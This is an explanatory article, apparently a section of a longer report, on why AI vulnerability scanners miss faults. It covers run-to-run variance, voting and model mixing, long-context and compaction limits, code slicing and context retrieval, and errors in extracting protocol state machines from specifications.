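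*P*(found at least once) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To reach a target probability *c*, the number of runs has to be at least:

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

If a model reports a fault in half of its runs, four runs are enough for a 90% chance of finding it. If it reports the fault in only 8% of runs, the same chance requires 28 runs, and five runs find the fault just 34% of the time. Semgrep cites an experiment by the security researcher Sean Heelan in which a model reported a known vulnerability in 8% of runs.

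Nobody knows *p* for a fault that hasn't been found yet. Putting an average detection rate into the formula gives the wrong answer because *p* varies so much between faults. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) provide unusually detailed evidence of this in *The History Is the Detector*. Their scanner uses ordinary software to pick out places in a program that resemble past vulnerabilities, then asks a model to judge each one. They scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini, which had the same 8,115 places to judge in every run.

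The ten runs each reported a similar number of findings, between 125 and 147. Together they reported 243 different findings, and an average run contained about 55% of them. If every finding had the same 55% chance of appearing in each run, about one would have appeared in all ten runs and about one in only a single run. Instead, 56 appeared in all ten, and many others appeared rarely, including 55 that appeared in only one. *PROBE* (2026) found a similar pattern in ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna as a bug finder.

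This is why each extra run tends to add fewer new findings. The second run on Pillow added an average of 32 and the third added 18. Three runs covered 76% of the ten-run total, and five covered 86%. Wu and colleagues estimate from the number of rare findings that endless repetition would produce about 302 in total, so ten runs missed about a fifth. They did not check the findings by running the program, so these figures measure how much the model would report, not how many vulnerabilities Pillow has.

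A single run gave some indication of which findings were stable. When the model reported the same location more than once within a run, for example under different rules, the finding appeared in all ten runs 73% of the time, compared with 16% for findings that rested on a single judgment. The model judged locations in small batches, and its verdicts within a batch tended to change together, so a change in its reasoning could add or remove several findings at once.

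### Why ten runs are worth less than the formula suggests

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a 2026 workshop paper by Simecek, Cadek and Buran of the security company AISLE, measures how far repeated runs are from being independent. The researchers tested each of 50 models ten times on each of 50 publicly known vulnerabilities, 25,000 trials in total. Repeated runs of the same model on the same vulnerability gave more similar results than they would have if the runs were independent and had the expected detection rate.

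They describe this with a beta-binomial model, in which the detection rate varies around a mean *m* instead of being fixed. The rate follows a beta distribution, a curve that can be bell-shaped or U-shaped. The concentration, *κ*, controls how widely the rate varies. When *κ* is large, almost every rate is close to *m*, and the simple formula works well. When *κ* is small, many rates are close to 0% or 100%, so repeating a scan mostly gives the same answer.

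The 50-model experiment gave a *κ* of about 6.8. The same group uses *κ* for the concentration in two related papers. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, call it by that name, and Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, give the full equation. In that form, the probability that *n* runs all miss a fault is:

*P*(all miss) = ∏ (*κ*(1 − *m*) + *i*) / (*κ* + *i*), for *i* from 0 to *n* − 1

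If a fault has a mean detection rate of 0.5 and a *κ* of 6.8, the first run misses it with probability 3.4 / 6.8, or 50%. After one miss, the second run misses it with probability 4.4 / 7.8, or 56%. After two, the third misses it with probability 5.4 / 8.8, or 61%, and after nine, the tenth misses it with probability 12.4 / 15.8, or 78%. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives a 1.8% chance that every run misses the fault. If the runs were independent, the chance would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the simple formula understates it by a factor of nearly 19.

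This can happen even if no run influences the next. Each run may be a fresh attempt with the same chance of finding the fault, but the user doesn't know that chance, and every miss makes it more likely that the model rarely notices this fault. The effect is larger for hard faults. With a mean detection rate of 0.08 and the same *κ*, 28 runs would find the fault about 61% of the time, compared with 90% if the rate were exactly 0.08 for every fault.

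The value of 6.8 should not be applied to code in general, because the researchers deliberately chose vulnerabilities that models found on some runs and missed on others. Ordinary programs also contain faults that a given model always finds or never finds, so repeated scans of ordinary code would probably be even more alike.

AISLE built HoF-Bench from 95 vulnerabilities that its own commercial system had found in eight open-source projects, including the security library OpenSSL and the download tool curl. It did not select them for unstable results. Simecek and colleagues ran ten small, inexpensive models on each vulnerability four times without a briefing about the code and four times with a generated one. They told the models which files to examine. Another model judged the reports and gave credit only to those that identified the right code, cause, conditions and impact.

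When a model found a vulnerability in at least one of its four runs, it missed the same vulnerability in at least one other run 62% of the time. On average, a single run found 68% of what the same model found in four. Repeating the scan therefore helped substantially, with the three extra runs adding 12 to 20 vulnerabilities per model. But a beta-binomial model again fitted the results much better than one that assumed independent runs, and all ten language models missed 11 of the 95 vulnerabilities in all four runs with the briefing. Nine of those 11 were in C projects.

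More capable models also tend to miss the same vulnerabilities. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight agents on vulnerabilities introduced by code changes. The best four, which used Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Opus 5.5, each found about three quarters of them. All eight agents missed the same 23 vulnerabilities, far more than they would have if their errors were independent.

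Repeating a scan doesn't help with faults that never reach the model. Wu and colleagues scanned a version of Pillow in which developers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities. The scanner's software had passed only five of them to the model. Repetition worked well for those five, since a typical run reported just one but ten runs together reported four. For the other 16, the scanner had either never picked out the relevant code or filtered it out before it reached the model.

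### Pooling, voting and mixing models

A team that runs several scans has to decide which findings to keep. It can keep every finding that any run reported (the union) or only those that several runs reported (a vote).

Suppose a model judges 1,000 pieces of code, 50 of which contain a real fault. In each run, it has a 50% chance of reporting each real fault, and it flags 5% of the 950 harmless pieces. The table shows the average results of applying different rules to five runs. The number of false alarms depends on whether the model makes new mistakes in each run or repeats the same ones.

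| Keep what appears in | Real faults kept | False alarms, if they are random | False alarms, if they repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single run | 25 | 48 | 48 |
| At least one of five runs | 48 | 215 | 48 |
| At least two of five runs | 41 | 21 | 48 |
| At least three of five runs | 25 | 1 | 48 |

If the mistakes are random, requiring a finding to appear in at least two of five runs catches more real faults than a single run and raises fewer than half as many false alarms, though it requires more scanning. Requiring a strict majority, three of five, removes almost all false alarms but finds no more faults than a single run. If the same mistakes recur in every run, voting removes none of them. The false SQL injection report in Snyk's test, for example, would pass any vote. Detection of real faults can also be less random than the table assumes, in which case combining runs helps less.

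Measured results show both kinds of mistake. In Tal and colleagues' data, pooling all five runs would have raised unmatched findings from an average of 71 per round of scans to 161, while matched findings would have grown by at most 14%. Keeping only findings that appeared in at least two runs would have removed 80 of the 161 unmatched ones, but some of those 80 may have been real flaws that Snyk Code missed.

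Voting cannot help much if the individual judgments are poor. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) combined four agents that each examined code from a different angle, such as security or correctness, using Claude Opus 4.5 for the harder judgments. This differs from repeating one scan, but it involves the same choice of rule for combining results. The test set had 100 vulnerable Python samples and 102 with the vulnerability fixed.

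With the agents' warnings pooled, the system flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable samples and 85% of the fixed ones. Precision was 48.8%, slightly worse than the 49.5% a tool would get by flagging every sample. A weighted vote reduced the share of fixed samples flagged to 35.3%, but found only 37.7% of the vulnerable ones. Under both rules, the system was about as likely to flag a fixed sample as a vulnerable one. The agents often could not tell a dangerous operation from the same operation with a check added, and no way of counting their votes could correct that.

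Strict voting also discards correct findings that only a minority of models report. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a system that accepts a finding only if at least 60% of its models agree. This rule reduced false alarms on repaired code, but the system missed more real vulnerabilities than most of the individual models did. In one case, a few models correctly reported a subtle flaw in how a program checked its input, but too few agreed for the system to accept the finding.

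Giving the best model more weight than the others can avoid some of this loss. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) combines one model that reads the source code with two that read different structural descriptions of it. A simple majority vote improved precision and recall by about 2% over the first model alone. Accepting a finding if the first model reported it, or if both of the others did, improved them by about 5%. The models received different information, so combining them could help more than combining identical runs.

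Mixing models from different companies is another way to get differing judgments. In AISLE's experiment with 50 vulnerabilities, the target was at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more. Running the strongest model repeatedly to reach this target cost $41, while a mixture of cheap models reached it for under $1. In HoF-Bench, one run from each of the four best models found an average of 68 vulnerabilities, compared with 65 for four runs of the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Twelve runs across three inexpensive models found 70 and cost $66, compared with $128 for the four Luna runs.

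In HoF-Bench, then, the gain was much larger in money saved than in vulnerabilities found. AISLE has a commercial interest in showing that a well-designed system doesn't need the most expensive models. But other researchers have also found that different models complement one another. In the test of 24 configurations, the best one found 160 flaws in two runs, while all of them together found 265.

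The benefit of adding other models seems to depend on how much freedom the models have. When Wu and colleagues gave other models the same places in Pillow to judge, ten runs of gpt-5-mini had already reported 97 to 99% of what each stronger model found. A single run of gpt-5-mini cost about $161, compared with about $900 for GPT-5.5. In Mjolnir, where agents search a project more freely, three models reported 44 distinct issues, and 36 of these were each reported by only one model.

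The benefit of mixing agents is also limited. In the test of agents on program changes, the three best agents together found about nine tenths of the vulnerabilities. All eight agents together found only one more vulnerability than the best four.

The effect on false alarms is less clear, because the two AISLE studies measured only how many known vulnerabilities the models found. Pooling the findings of several models also pools their mistakes. After four runs and an automatic review, the models in HoF-Bench reported 3.4 to 4.1 distinct findings for every known vulnerability they found. The researchers did not check whether the other findings were false alarms or additional real flaws. Pooling is therefore most attractive when software can test each finding, as Mjolnir does by building demonstrations. If a person has to investigate every report, it is more practical to start with findings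 that appear at least twice and look at the rest later if there is time.

### What a single "no findings" report is worth

The more often a model misses a kind of fault, the less a clean report lowers the probability that such a fault is present. If the model never raises false alarms, a clean report multiplies the odds of a fault by the model's miss rate.

Suppose a change to a program has a 20% chance of having introduced a vulnerability, which is odds of 1 to 4. The best agents of late 2026 miss about a quarter of such vulnerabilities, so if one of them reports nothing, the odds fall to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. The same agents find only about half of the harder vulnerabilities, those that most other agents miss. For these, a clean report would lower the probability from 20% to only 11%. For a flaw like the one in Responsive Lightbox, which the tested models never reported, the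 probability would stay at 20%.

Further clean scans help less and less. If the model can never find a certain 10% of vulnerabilities, close to the share that every model missed in HoF-Bench, no number of clean scans can bring the probability that a vulnerability is present below about 2.4%. A different model, a conventional analyser or a human reviewer might find vulnerabilities that this model cannot.

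A clean report also covers only the code that the model examined and the kinds of fault it was checking for. In the Pillow test, a clean report would have given no evidence about the 16 vulnerabilities that never reached the model. To interpret a clean result, a team needs to know which files the agent opened, what the prompt asked for and how many times the scan ran.

The same caution applies when a finding disappears between scans. Semgrep warns that many vulnerability trackers treat a missing finding as fixed. They may close the ticket, then open a duplicate when a later scan finds the fault again. A team can avoid this by checking the reported lines directly before closing the ticket.

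## Why do models miss faults in long or complex code?

A language model can miss a fault in a large program because the code that reveals it does not fit in the context window. Even when that code fits, the model can miss the fault because it uses long inputs poorly or fails to combine facts from several distant places. A bigger window solves only the first problem, so a model that accepts a million tokens can still miss faults in a short program.

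### Code that does not fit in the window

When an input is too long, some software cuts off the end. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviews 15 papers on vulnerability detection, eight of which used at least one model with a window of at most 512 tokens, roughly 50 lines of code. Many of the functions labelled vulnerable in the datasets are longer than that. If the cut removes the faulty lines, the remaining code is harmless but still labelled "vulnerable", which distorts both the model's training and its test score.

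Current context windows have room for almost any single function, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, found functions of more than 276,000 tokens in PrimeVul, a widely used collection of vulnerable C and C++ functions and their repaired versions. A model's reasoning also takes up space. *Reva* (2026) compares several detectors on PrimeVul and reports that the agents among them sometimes returned no verdict, usually because their reasoning ran past the token limit. The comparison counts those functions as harmless. A security scanner that did the same would report no faults in code it had not finished analyzing.

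An agent that works for a long time fills its context window with files, search results and its own notes. Scaffolds handle this by compaction, in which the model summarizes its work so far and the summary replaces the full record. Suppose an agent reads a function that escapes user input only when a certain setting is on. If the summary mentions the escaping but not the setting, the agent may later dismiss a real injection flaw. It could reopen the file, but nothing left in its context would prompt it to do so.

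Many scaffolds summarise the model's context only when the window is nearly full. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes how a coding agent that has already located a bug can keep filling its context with long search results until the limit forces a summary. The paper proposes training the model to choose when to summarise and what to keep.

It is unclear how much compaction harms security work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compares five compaction methods on three benchmarks of long tasks, using four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. No method consistently beat the default, in which the model summarises its own work. Even saving the full record to disk, where the agent could look things up, gave no consistent advantage. Either the lost details mattered little or the agents made poor use of the saved record. But agents build something in these benchmarks,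 and the half-finished product preserves much of what they have learned. A security review may leave only the summary, so an omission could matter more.

### Code that fits but gets too little weight

To produce each token, a model uses a mechanism called attention to weight the earlier tokens and combine their information. It calculates the weights from scores, using the same kind of formula that turns scores into probabilities when it picks a word, so the weights always add up to 100%.

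Suppose that one token carries the decisive fact and scores 10 points higher than each of *N* irrelevant tokens. Its weight is then:

*w* = exp(10) / (exp(10) + *N*)

The decisive token gets 45% of the attention weight among 27,000 irrelevant tokens, and 18% among 100,000. Lookalike tokens reduce its weight far more. If just ten of them score as highly as the decisive token, its weight cannot exceed one eleventh, or 9%, however short the input is. These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict any model's performance, because real models make many such calculations in parallel and in successive layers, and training can widen the gaps between scores.

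Tests have found that models often perform worse on longer inputs. *AOCI* (2026) cites a test of 18 leading models whose performance fell as the input grew, an effect known as context rot, and later work that found a decline even when the input contained all the necessary evidence. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a set of multiple-choice questions about code, with inputs from 32,000 to a million tokens. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the amount of code, and some models became much worse past a certain length. This shows that a model with a large context window does not necessarily use it well. However, the models tested include GPT-4o, which is now very old, so the results give little idea of how well the models of late 2026 perform.

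Within a single function, models may do better when the code is longer. *SoK* (2025) reports that models detected vulnerabilities better in longer functions, and that the flaw's position made no significant difference. Longer functions may contain more of the evidence, or models may simply be more likely to flag them.

### Facts that the model has to join

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, separated finding the right code from reasoning about it. They took automated tests from 14 Python projects, hid the expected result of each check and asked seven models to work it out. In one version, the model received only files that the program used when it ran the test. Even then, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, got only 69.1% of the answers right at the first attempt. It got 58.5% when a keyword search picked the files instead.

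Imperfect file selection therefore lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the model still failed 31% of the questions when given the right files. Some of those failures were only formatting errors, but for every model at least half were wrong values. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and newer models would probably score higher.

The same researchers asked the models to list every file that a test uses, given a mixture of relevant and irrelevant files. When a quarter of the material was relevant, roughly 80% of the files listed by GPT-4.1 Mini, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 were correct, but the models found only about a third of the files the test used. Removing all the irrelevant files raised the share they found to no more than 39%. Wang and colleagues conclude that models recognise direct imports but fail to trace dependencies beyond them. The 20,000-token prompt limit may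 also explain part of the shortfall, since some prompts may not have had room for every relevant file.

In security review, a model can miss a flaw by misreading a single step in a data flow. If it follows each step correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will follow a four-step flow correctly 66% of the time and an eight-step flow only 43% of the time.

### A kernel flaw in 27,000 and 100,000 tokens

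Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (May 2025) describes the experiment that Semgrep cites for its 8% detection rate. Heelan had already found a flaw by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He then tested how often OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that newer ones have since replaced, would find it too.

The flaw is a use-after-free, in which a program frees memory and then keeps using it. If a client tries to log in on a session that is already valid, the kernel frees the record of the session's user. To detect the flaw, the model has to establish how a client can reach that state, that the login code can finish without creating a new record, and that other code may still read the old one.

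Heelan first gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code (27,000 tokens), covering the login command, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that receives requests and passes them on. He asked it to look for use-after-free flaws. It found the known flaw in eight of 100 runs. Heelan counted 66 runs that reported no bug and 28 false reports. He does not explain why these figures add up to 102, but some runs may have produced more than one report.

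He then supplied the code for all the commands, about 12,000 lines (100,000 tokens), and o3 found the flaw in one run out of 100. With so few successes, the true rates are uncertain. Their 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to show uncertainty in a proportion, are about 4% to 15% for the shorter input and 0.2% to 5% for the longer one. If the true rates were equal, the chance of a gap at least this wide would be about 3.5% by Fisher's exact test. The drop is probably real, though it could be much smaller or larger than eightfold.

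A smaller loss at each of the three steps could produce such a drop. If the steps were independent and equally hard, an overall success rate of 8% would mean that o3 got each one right 43% of the time, and a rate of 1% would mean 22%, about half as often.

The longer input also contained a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, in the code that logs a user off. He noticed a report of it in the output of the other runs. Two connections can share one session, so one can log off and release the user's record while the other is still using it. The shorter input had left out the logoff command. A run that reported the new flaw instead of the old one would still have counted as a miss. Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

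### Length, irrelevant code or depth?

Heelan's longer input had both more tokens and more suspicious-looking code. In *Large Language Models Cannot Reliably Detect Vulnerabilities in JavaScript*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of irrelevant code in small programs. They collected 1,437 JavaScript projects, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version, with about 5,000 tokens of code on average. They then inserted calls that look dangerous but handle only fixed, harmless data, such as a database command with no outside input. In a separate version, they scrambled the names and structure of the code, which usually makes a program longer.

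The table gives each model's F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) and is low if either is low.

| Model | Original code | Scrambled code | Code with decoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6% | 33.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9% | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 34.7% | 26.7% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 22.9% | 17.2% |
| Gemini Flash | 30.1% | 26.1% | 17.3% |
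| GPT-5 Mini | 29.8% | 25.6% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 26.3% | 22.4% | 5.8% |

Decoys hurt every model more than scrambling did. Claude's precision fell from 37.2% to 4.4% and its recall from 34.8% to 4.0%, so the decoys both added false alarms and displaced real flaws from its reports. Suspicious calls are far denser in the test than in ordinary code, which probably exaggerates the effect.

Ordinary surrounding code also does some harm. When Fei and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the relevant snippet instead of the whole project, its precision rose from 37.3% to 61.2%, while its recall stayed at 28%. The rest of the project had caused false alarms but had not made the model miss more real flaws.

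Adding even related code can make a model worse at finding faults. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, published in April 2026, tests whether a model does better when it also sees a function's callers (the functions that call it) or its callees (the functions it calls). Some flaws are hard to recognise without this context. For example, a function in the version-control library libgit2 can report success but return an empty pointer, which is harmful only if a caller uses the pointer without checking it, as one caller does.

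Adding callers or callees to the input did not consistently help any of the four small models in the study. Three of the 12 comparisons between types of input showed a statistically significant difference. Adding callees reduced GPT-4.1 Mini's detection rate from 74% to 54% on the same 237 functions, and adding callers reduced GPT-5 Mini's rate from 88% to 77% on 213 functions. In the third, GPT-4.1 Mini did worse with callees than with callers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a detection rate of 97 to 98% with every type of input.

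These prompts were too short for context-window overflow to explain the losses. For C code, they averaged about 2,400 tokens without the extra functions and 4,600 to 4,800 with them. But because the test contains only vulnerable functions, a model that became more cautious about flagging code after seeing more of it would score worse, even if it also raised fewer false alarms. Claude's results also left almost no room for improvement.

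Misleading code and long chains of reasoning seem to hurt performance more than length alone, at least up to about 30,000 tokens. When Wang and colleagues increased the code retrieved by keyword search from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, models' scores changed by between −3 and +4 percentage points. The WordPress tests also showed no simple link between the size of a plugin and the difficulty of its flaw. The evidence is weaker beyond 30,000 tokens, because longer inputs usually contain more distractions too. None of these experiments varied length, distraction and depth separately, and most used models from 2025.

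### Cutting the program down to a slice

If irrelevant code makes models miss faults, removing it from the model's input should help. One way to do this is to extract a program slice, which keeps only the lines that can affect a chosen operation. *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) extracts slices from a code property graph, which records the program's syntax, the order in which its statements can run, and which statements depend on others.

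One of their examples is a flaw in a Linux wireless driver, which in simplified form looks like this:

```c
len = packet_length(packet);
if (len > buffer_size)
    return drop(packet);
extend_buffer(packet, len + offset);
```

The check compares the buffer's size with `len`, but the last line needs room for `len + offset`, so a packet that passes the check can still overflow the buffer. In the real driver, these steps are part of an 85-line function. LLMxCPG reduces it as follows:

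1. A language model reads the code and writes a search query for the graph. Here the query asks for every path from the packet's length to the call that extends the buffer.
2. An analysis tool called Joern runs the query and returns the paths.
3. A standard query finds the other variables that appear on the same lines as the path, such as the buffer's size.
4. Joern works backwards from the path and those variables to collect the code that influences them.
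5. A second language model reads the resulting slice, 18 lines long in this case, and classifies it as vulnerable or safe.

The slices were 68 to 91% smaller than the original code on average, depending on the dataset, but the system's classifications were still unreliable. On real functions it had not seen in training, it classified 60% correctly, compared with 51% for the best older detector. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would score 50%. It also scored 60% on vulnerabilities published in 2025, after its training data ended.

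The query determines which code the second model receives. Three security experts examined 25 queries from cases that the system got wrong. Of these, 40% targeted a different type of flaw, and another 32% targeted the right type but missed essential context. In cases where the final verdict was correct, 24% of the queries still did not properly capture the flaw, so the second model sometimes reached the right answer from the wrong slice of code.

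The method also leaves out some kinds of fault. Lekssays and colleagues excluded race conditions, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, because a graph of the static code cannot model them reliably. The logoff flaw in Heelan's experiment is a race condition. The model that writes the query also has to read the unsliced code first. They limited that code to 32,000 tokens, which excluded 24 of the 81 suitable vulnerabilities from 2025. Accuracy fell to 33% on a few samples with more than seven levels of nesting, although it held up on long files.

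### Selecting and describing the surrounding code

Li and colleagues' system, CPRVul, keeps the function under review whole and selects which context to include with it. One of their examples shows why the choice of context matters. In the database program MariaDB, a one-line function that reported whether an expression was constant always returned "true". The line looks harmless, and the fault appears only in the query optimiser, which relies on the result and can crash when it is wrong.

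CPRVul uses a code property graph to collect the callers and callees of the function under review, along with the global variables it uses. GPT-4.1 then writes a short security profile of each. For a caller, the profile records where the data comes from, whether the caller has sanitised it and how the caller uses the result. GPT-4.1 also scores each item's relevance, and the system keeps the highest-scoring items that fit. Finally, a model from the Qwen family reads the function with the selected context and judges whether it is vulnerable. Li and colleagues trained the Qwen model on explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote using the official vulnerability description and the fix, neither of which the Qwen model is given during testing.

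CPRVul correctly classified 67.8% of the functions in a PrimeVul test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless ones. The best detector that saw only the function classified 56.7% correctly, but it was also a much smaller model. Li and colleagues measured LLMxCPG's accuracy at 50.4% on PrimeVul, no better than guessing, whereas Lekssays and colleagues reported 72.5% on their own sample of 80 functions. The difference in samples may explain much of this gap, because LLMxCPG targets a few kinds of memory error and PrimeVul contains many other flaws.

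Giving a model better-chosen code helps little if the model can't connect that code to the function under review. Most of CPRVul's gain came from training the model to reason. Across three datasets, removing the profiles and the ranking lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points, while removing the trained reasoning lowered it by 12.5 to 21.4 points, to about 52%. Two older, smaller models also got no benefit from the selected context.

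A profile is a summary, so it carries the same risk as compaction. If GPT-4.1 describes a caller's data as sanitised but omits an exception, the final model cannot discover it. The system also collects only direct callers and callees, so it would miss evidence three calls away, which is as far as Heelan had to go to include all the necessary code. Li and colleagues tested only functions of up to 1,024 tokens, so their results are weak evidence about longer ones. The gains were largest for flaws in permissions and access control. Results were mixed for double frees, in which a program releases the same memory twice. Detecting them requires tracking the order of events, and accuracy fell by 7 points on one dataset, though from only 29 samples.

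### Fetching code to test a hypothesis

Slicing and profiling both select the context before the model has proposed a possible fault. In *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026), the proposed fault comes first and guides the search for context. A stronger model, the planner, reads the function, proposes a possible vulnerability and requests the evidence that would confirm or refute it. A small model, the explorer, searches the project and returns its findings. The planner then revises its hypothesis and sends another request, typically for about ten rounds. It must describe how an attacker could trigger the flaw before labeling a function vulnerable, and identify what protects the function before labeling it harmless.

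In Sun and Meng's main example, a method for publishing a draft record looks safe because it checks that the user has permission to publish. But unlike the checks in similar methods for reading, editing and deleting drafts, this check doesn't specify which draft the user wants to access. Under the default settings, anyone passes the general check, so an attacker can publish someone else's draft. The planner needs all of these facts to find the problem, and they are in different files.

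Sun and Meng tested DREA on 100 pairs of Python functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one, and counted a pair as correct only if the planner judged both versions correctly. Guessing randomly on each function would get 25% of pairs right. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 19% when it read only the function and 42% with DREA. The score rose from 26% to 34% for GLM-4.7 and from 21% to 30% for GPT-5.2.

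They also varied what DeepSeek-V3.2 could see:

| What the model had | Vulnerable functions flagged | Repaired functions flagged | Pairs correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The function only | 39% | 32% | 19% |
| The whole file | 57% | 41% | 26% |
| The function and direct use of the search tools | 73% | 64% | 24% |
| DREA | 80% | 45% | 42% |

The model that used the search tools directly could reach the same code as DREA, but it flagged almost two thirds of the repaired functions. It processed an average of 442,000 tokens per function, against 88,000 for DREA's planner. This fits the idea that raw search results crowd out useful evidence, although the comparison is imperfect because DREA used a different model to search.

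When DREA with DeepSeek-V3.2 missed a vulnerability, its two models together had used an average of 1.7 million tokens, compared with 1.2 million when it found one. Hard cases probably lead to longer searches, so this does not prove that searching caused the failures, but it suggests that a larger token budget would not prevent many of them.

DREA can leave out anything that the planner does not request or the explorer fails to report. It also needs a person or another tool to choose the function to examine. It did well on flaws with a visible path from source to sink, getting 69% of pairs right for cross-site scripting with DeepSeek-V3.2. For improper access control, where the model must detect that a protection is missing, the three planners got between 0% and 20% right. These figures come from small groups of functions.

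Even when DREA correctly flagged a vulnerable function, its explanation was wrong in 55% of cases with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 32% with GPT-5.2. Sun and Meng measured this by having GPT-4.1 compare the planner's explanations with the official descriptions of the flaws, and two human researchers agreed with its judgments on at least 94% of a sample. When the reasoning was wrong, the models often gave a generic complaint about insufficient input validation. Fetching more code does not fix this problem, but splitting the reasoning into smaller questions might.

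## What goes wrong when the input is a specification?

A protocol specification sets out which messages two programs may exchange and how each must respond. A language model reading one can drop a condition or add a rule that isn't there, and nobody can run the document to catch the mistake. The best systems recover most of the rules in some mobile-network standards, but experts still have to check the results.

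### Why analysts need the standard

An analyst can find some faults only by knowing which messages the protocol allows at each point. Misreading the standard can also create a vulnerability. *RFCLLM* (Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) gives an example from SCTP, a protocol for carrying data between two computers. Each side chooses a number, called a tag, that the other must put in its packets, which makes the packets hard to forge. If an unexpected request to connect arrives at a certain stage of the setup, the receiver must reply with "the same parameters" it sent originally. A reasonable reader could think this refers to the wrong one of two tags. A program based on that reading would let an attacker inject forged packets and take over the connection.

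### A login protocol with three states

Analysts often turn a standard's rules into a state machine, which lists the situations a program can be in (its states) and the events that move it from one to another (its transitions). A simple login protocol might have three states:

| Current state | Event and condition | Action | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logged out | The correct password arrives | Send a code to the user's phone | Waiting for code |
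| Waiting for code | The correct code arrives and is less than five minutes old | Open the account | Logged in |
| Waiting for code | A wrong or expired code arrives | Show an error | Logged out |
| Logged in | The user logs out | Close the account | Logged out |

Each row is a transition (*s*, *e*, *s*′, *a*), meaning that event *e* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ and triggers action *a*. The full definition also includes the starting state, here "Logged out", and any final states.

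A testing tool can use the table to send each message at the wrong moment, and a verification tool can search every possible path for one that reaches "Logged in" without a code.

### Rules scattered across documents

Few standards have such a tidy table. *Drishti* (Ramachandran, Csikor and Divakaran, 2026) reports that 3GPP, the consortium behind the mobile-network standards, has more than 13,000 technical specifications and revises them every quarter. These documents constantly refer to one another to avoid repetition. *CellSecInspector* (2025) describes reading them as slow even for experts.

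The standards for internet protocols, called RFCs, are often shorter. The six that *RFCAudit* (2025) compares with code are between 19 and 54 pages long. But RFCs also contain contradictions and omissions. *RFCScope* (Pawagi, Shao and colleagues) classifies 273 officially verified technical corrections to RFCs published over 11 years. Of these, 202 concerned contradictions and 37 missing information. In one case, an RFC allowed a length of up to 128, while another RFC that it cited set the maximum at 96.

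Suppose the login standard splits its rules across three sections. Section 3 has the server log the user in when the correct code arrives, section 8 makes codes expire after five minutes, and section 12 lets a client that loses its connection resume its session. A model that reads only section 3 will miss the time limit, so an analyst relying on its output could overlook a server that accepts expired codes. A model that reads only section 12 may treat a "session" as starting when the user enters the password. It could then add a false transition from "Waiting for code" to "Logged in", and the analyst would report a login bypass that the standard doesn't allow.

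Chen and colleagues tested eight models on 16 protocols. One task was to name the conditions that move a protocol from one given state to another. Models often gave incomplete conditions, such as "A" where the standard required "A and B". Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, got 92% right when it had a complete transition table, but 28% when it had passages of the RFC that a person had selected. It got 22% with passages selected by another model, about the same as the 24% it got from memory with no text.

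The drop from 92% to 28% probably exaggerates the difficulty of reading prose. A model given the table could copy the expected answer, but with the RFC it had to find its own wording, and one of the two automatic judges scored answers by how similar their wording was to the expected answer. Even so, the model did no better with the automatically selected passages than with none, which suggests finding the right text is a large part of the problem.

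### Extracting state machines from mobile-network standards

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Extraction of Protocol State Machines from 3GPP Specifications*, built a system called SpecGPT to limit both kinds of error. It works as follows:

1. Software strips out clutter such as tables of contents and page headers. It then joins neighbouring subsections, so that each piece of text covers one topic.
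2. A model receives each piece together with the text before it. The prompt asks for official state names only, and for each condition and action as separate, word-for-word quotations.
3. If a piece refers to another section, the system finds that section by its number and adds it to the prompt.
4. Software discards badly formatted answers and made-up states such as "Unknown".
5. Five models from different companies each produce a set of transitions, and the system keeps those that a majority found.

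The process is not fully automatic, because people also had to remove obvious inconsistencies between the models' answers before the vote.

The researchers tested SpecGPT on three 5G protocols. NAS connects phones to the core of the network, NGAP connects base stations to the core, and PFCP controls how the network forwards users' data. Experts spent more than 210 hours building reference state machines. The table shows how well SpecGPT recovered their transitions.

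| Protocol | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NAS | 92% | 90% |
| PFCP | 86% | 90% |
| NGAP | 71% | 68% |

All five models found all 18 states in NAS, but they did worse on transitions. Individually, their precision on transitions was only 62 to 80%, mainly because they invented some. Different models tended to invent different ones, so voting removed many of them, but voting cannot restore a condition that most of the models overlooked.

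When Zhang and colleagues asked models to produce the state machines directly from what they had learned in training, the F1 score was only 15%, compared with 91% for SpecGPT on NAS. The study used models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones would probably do better.

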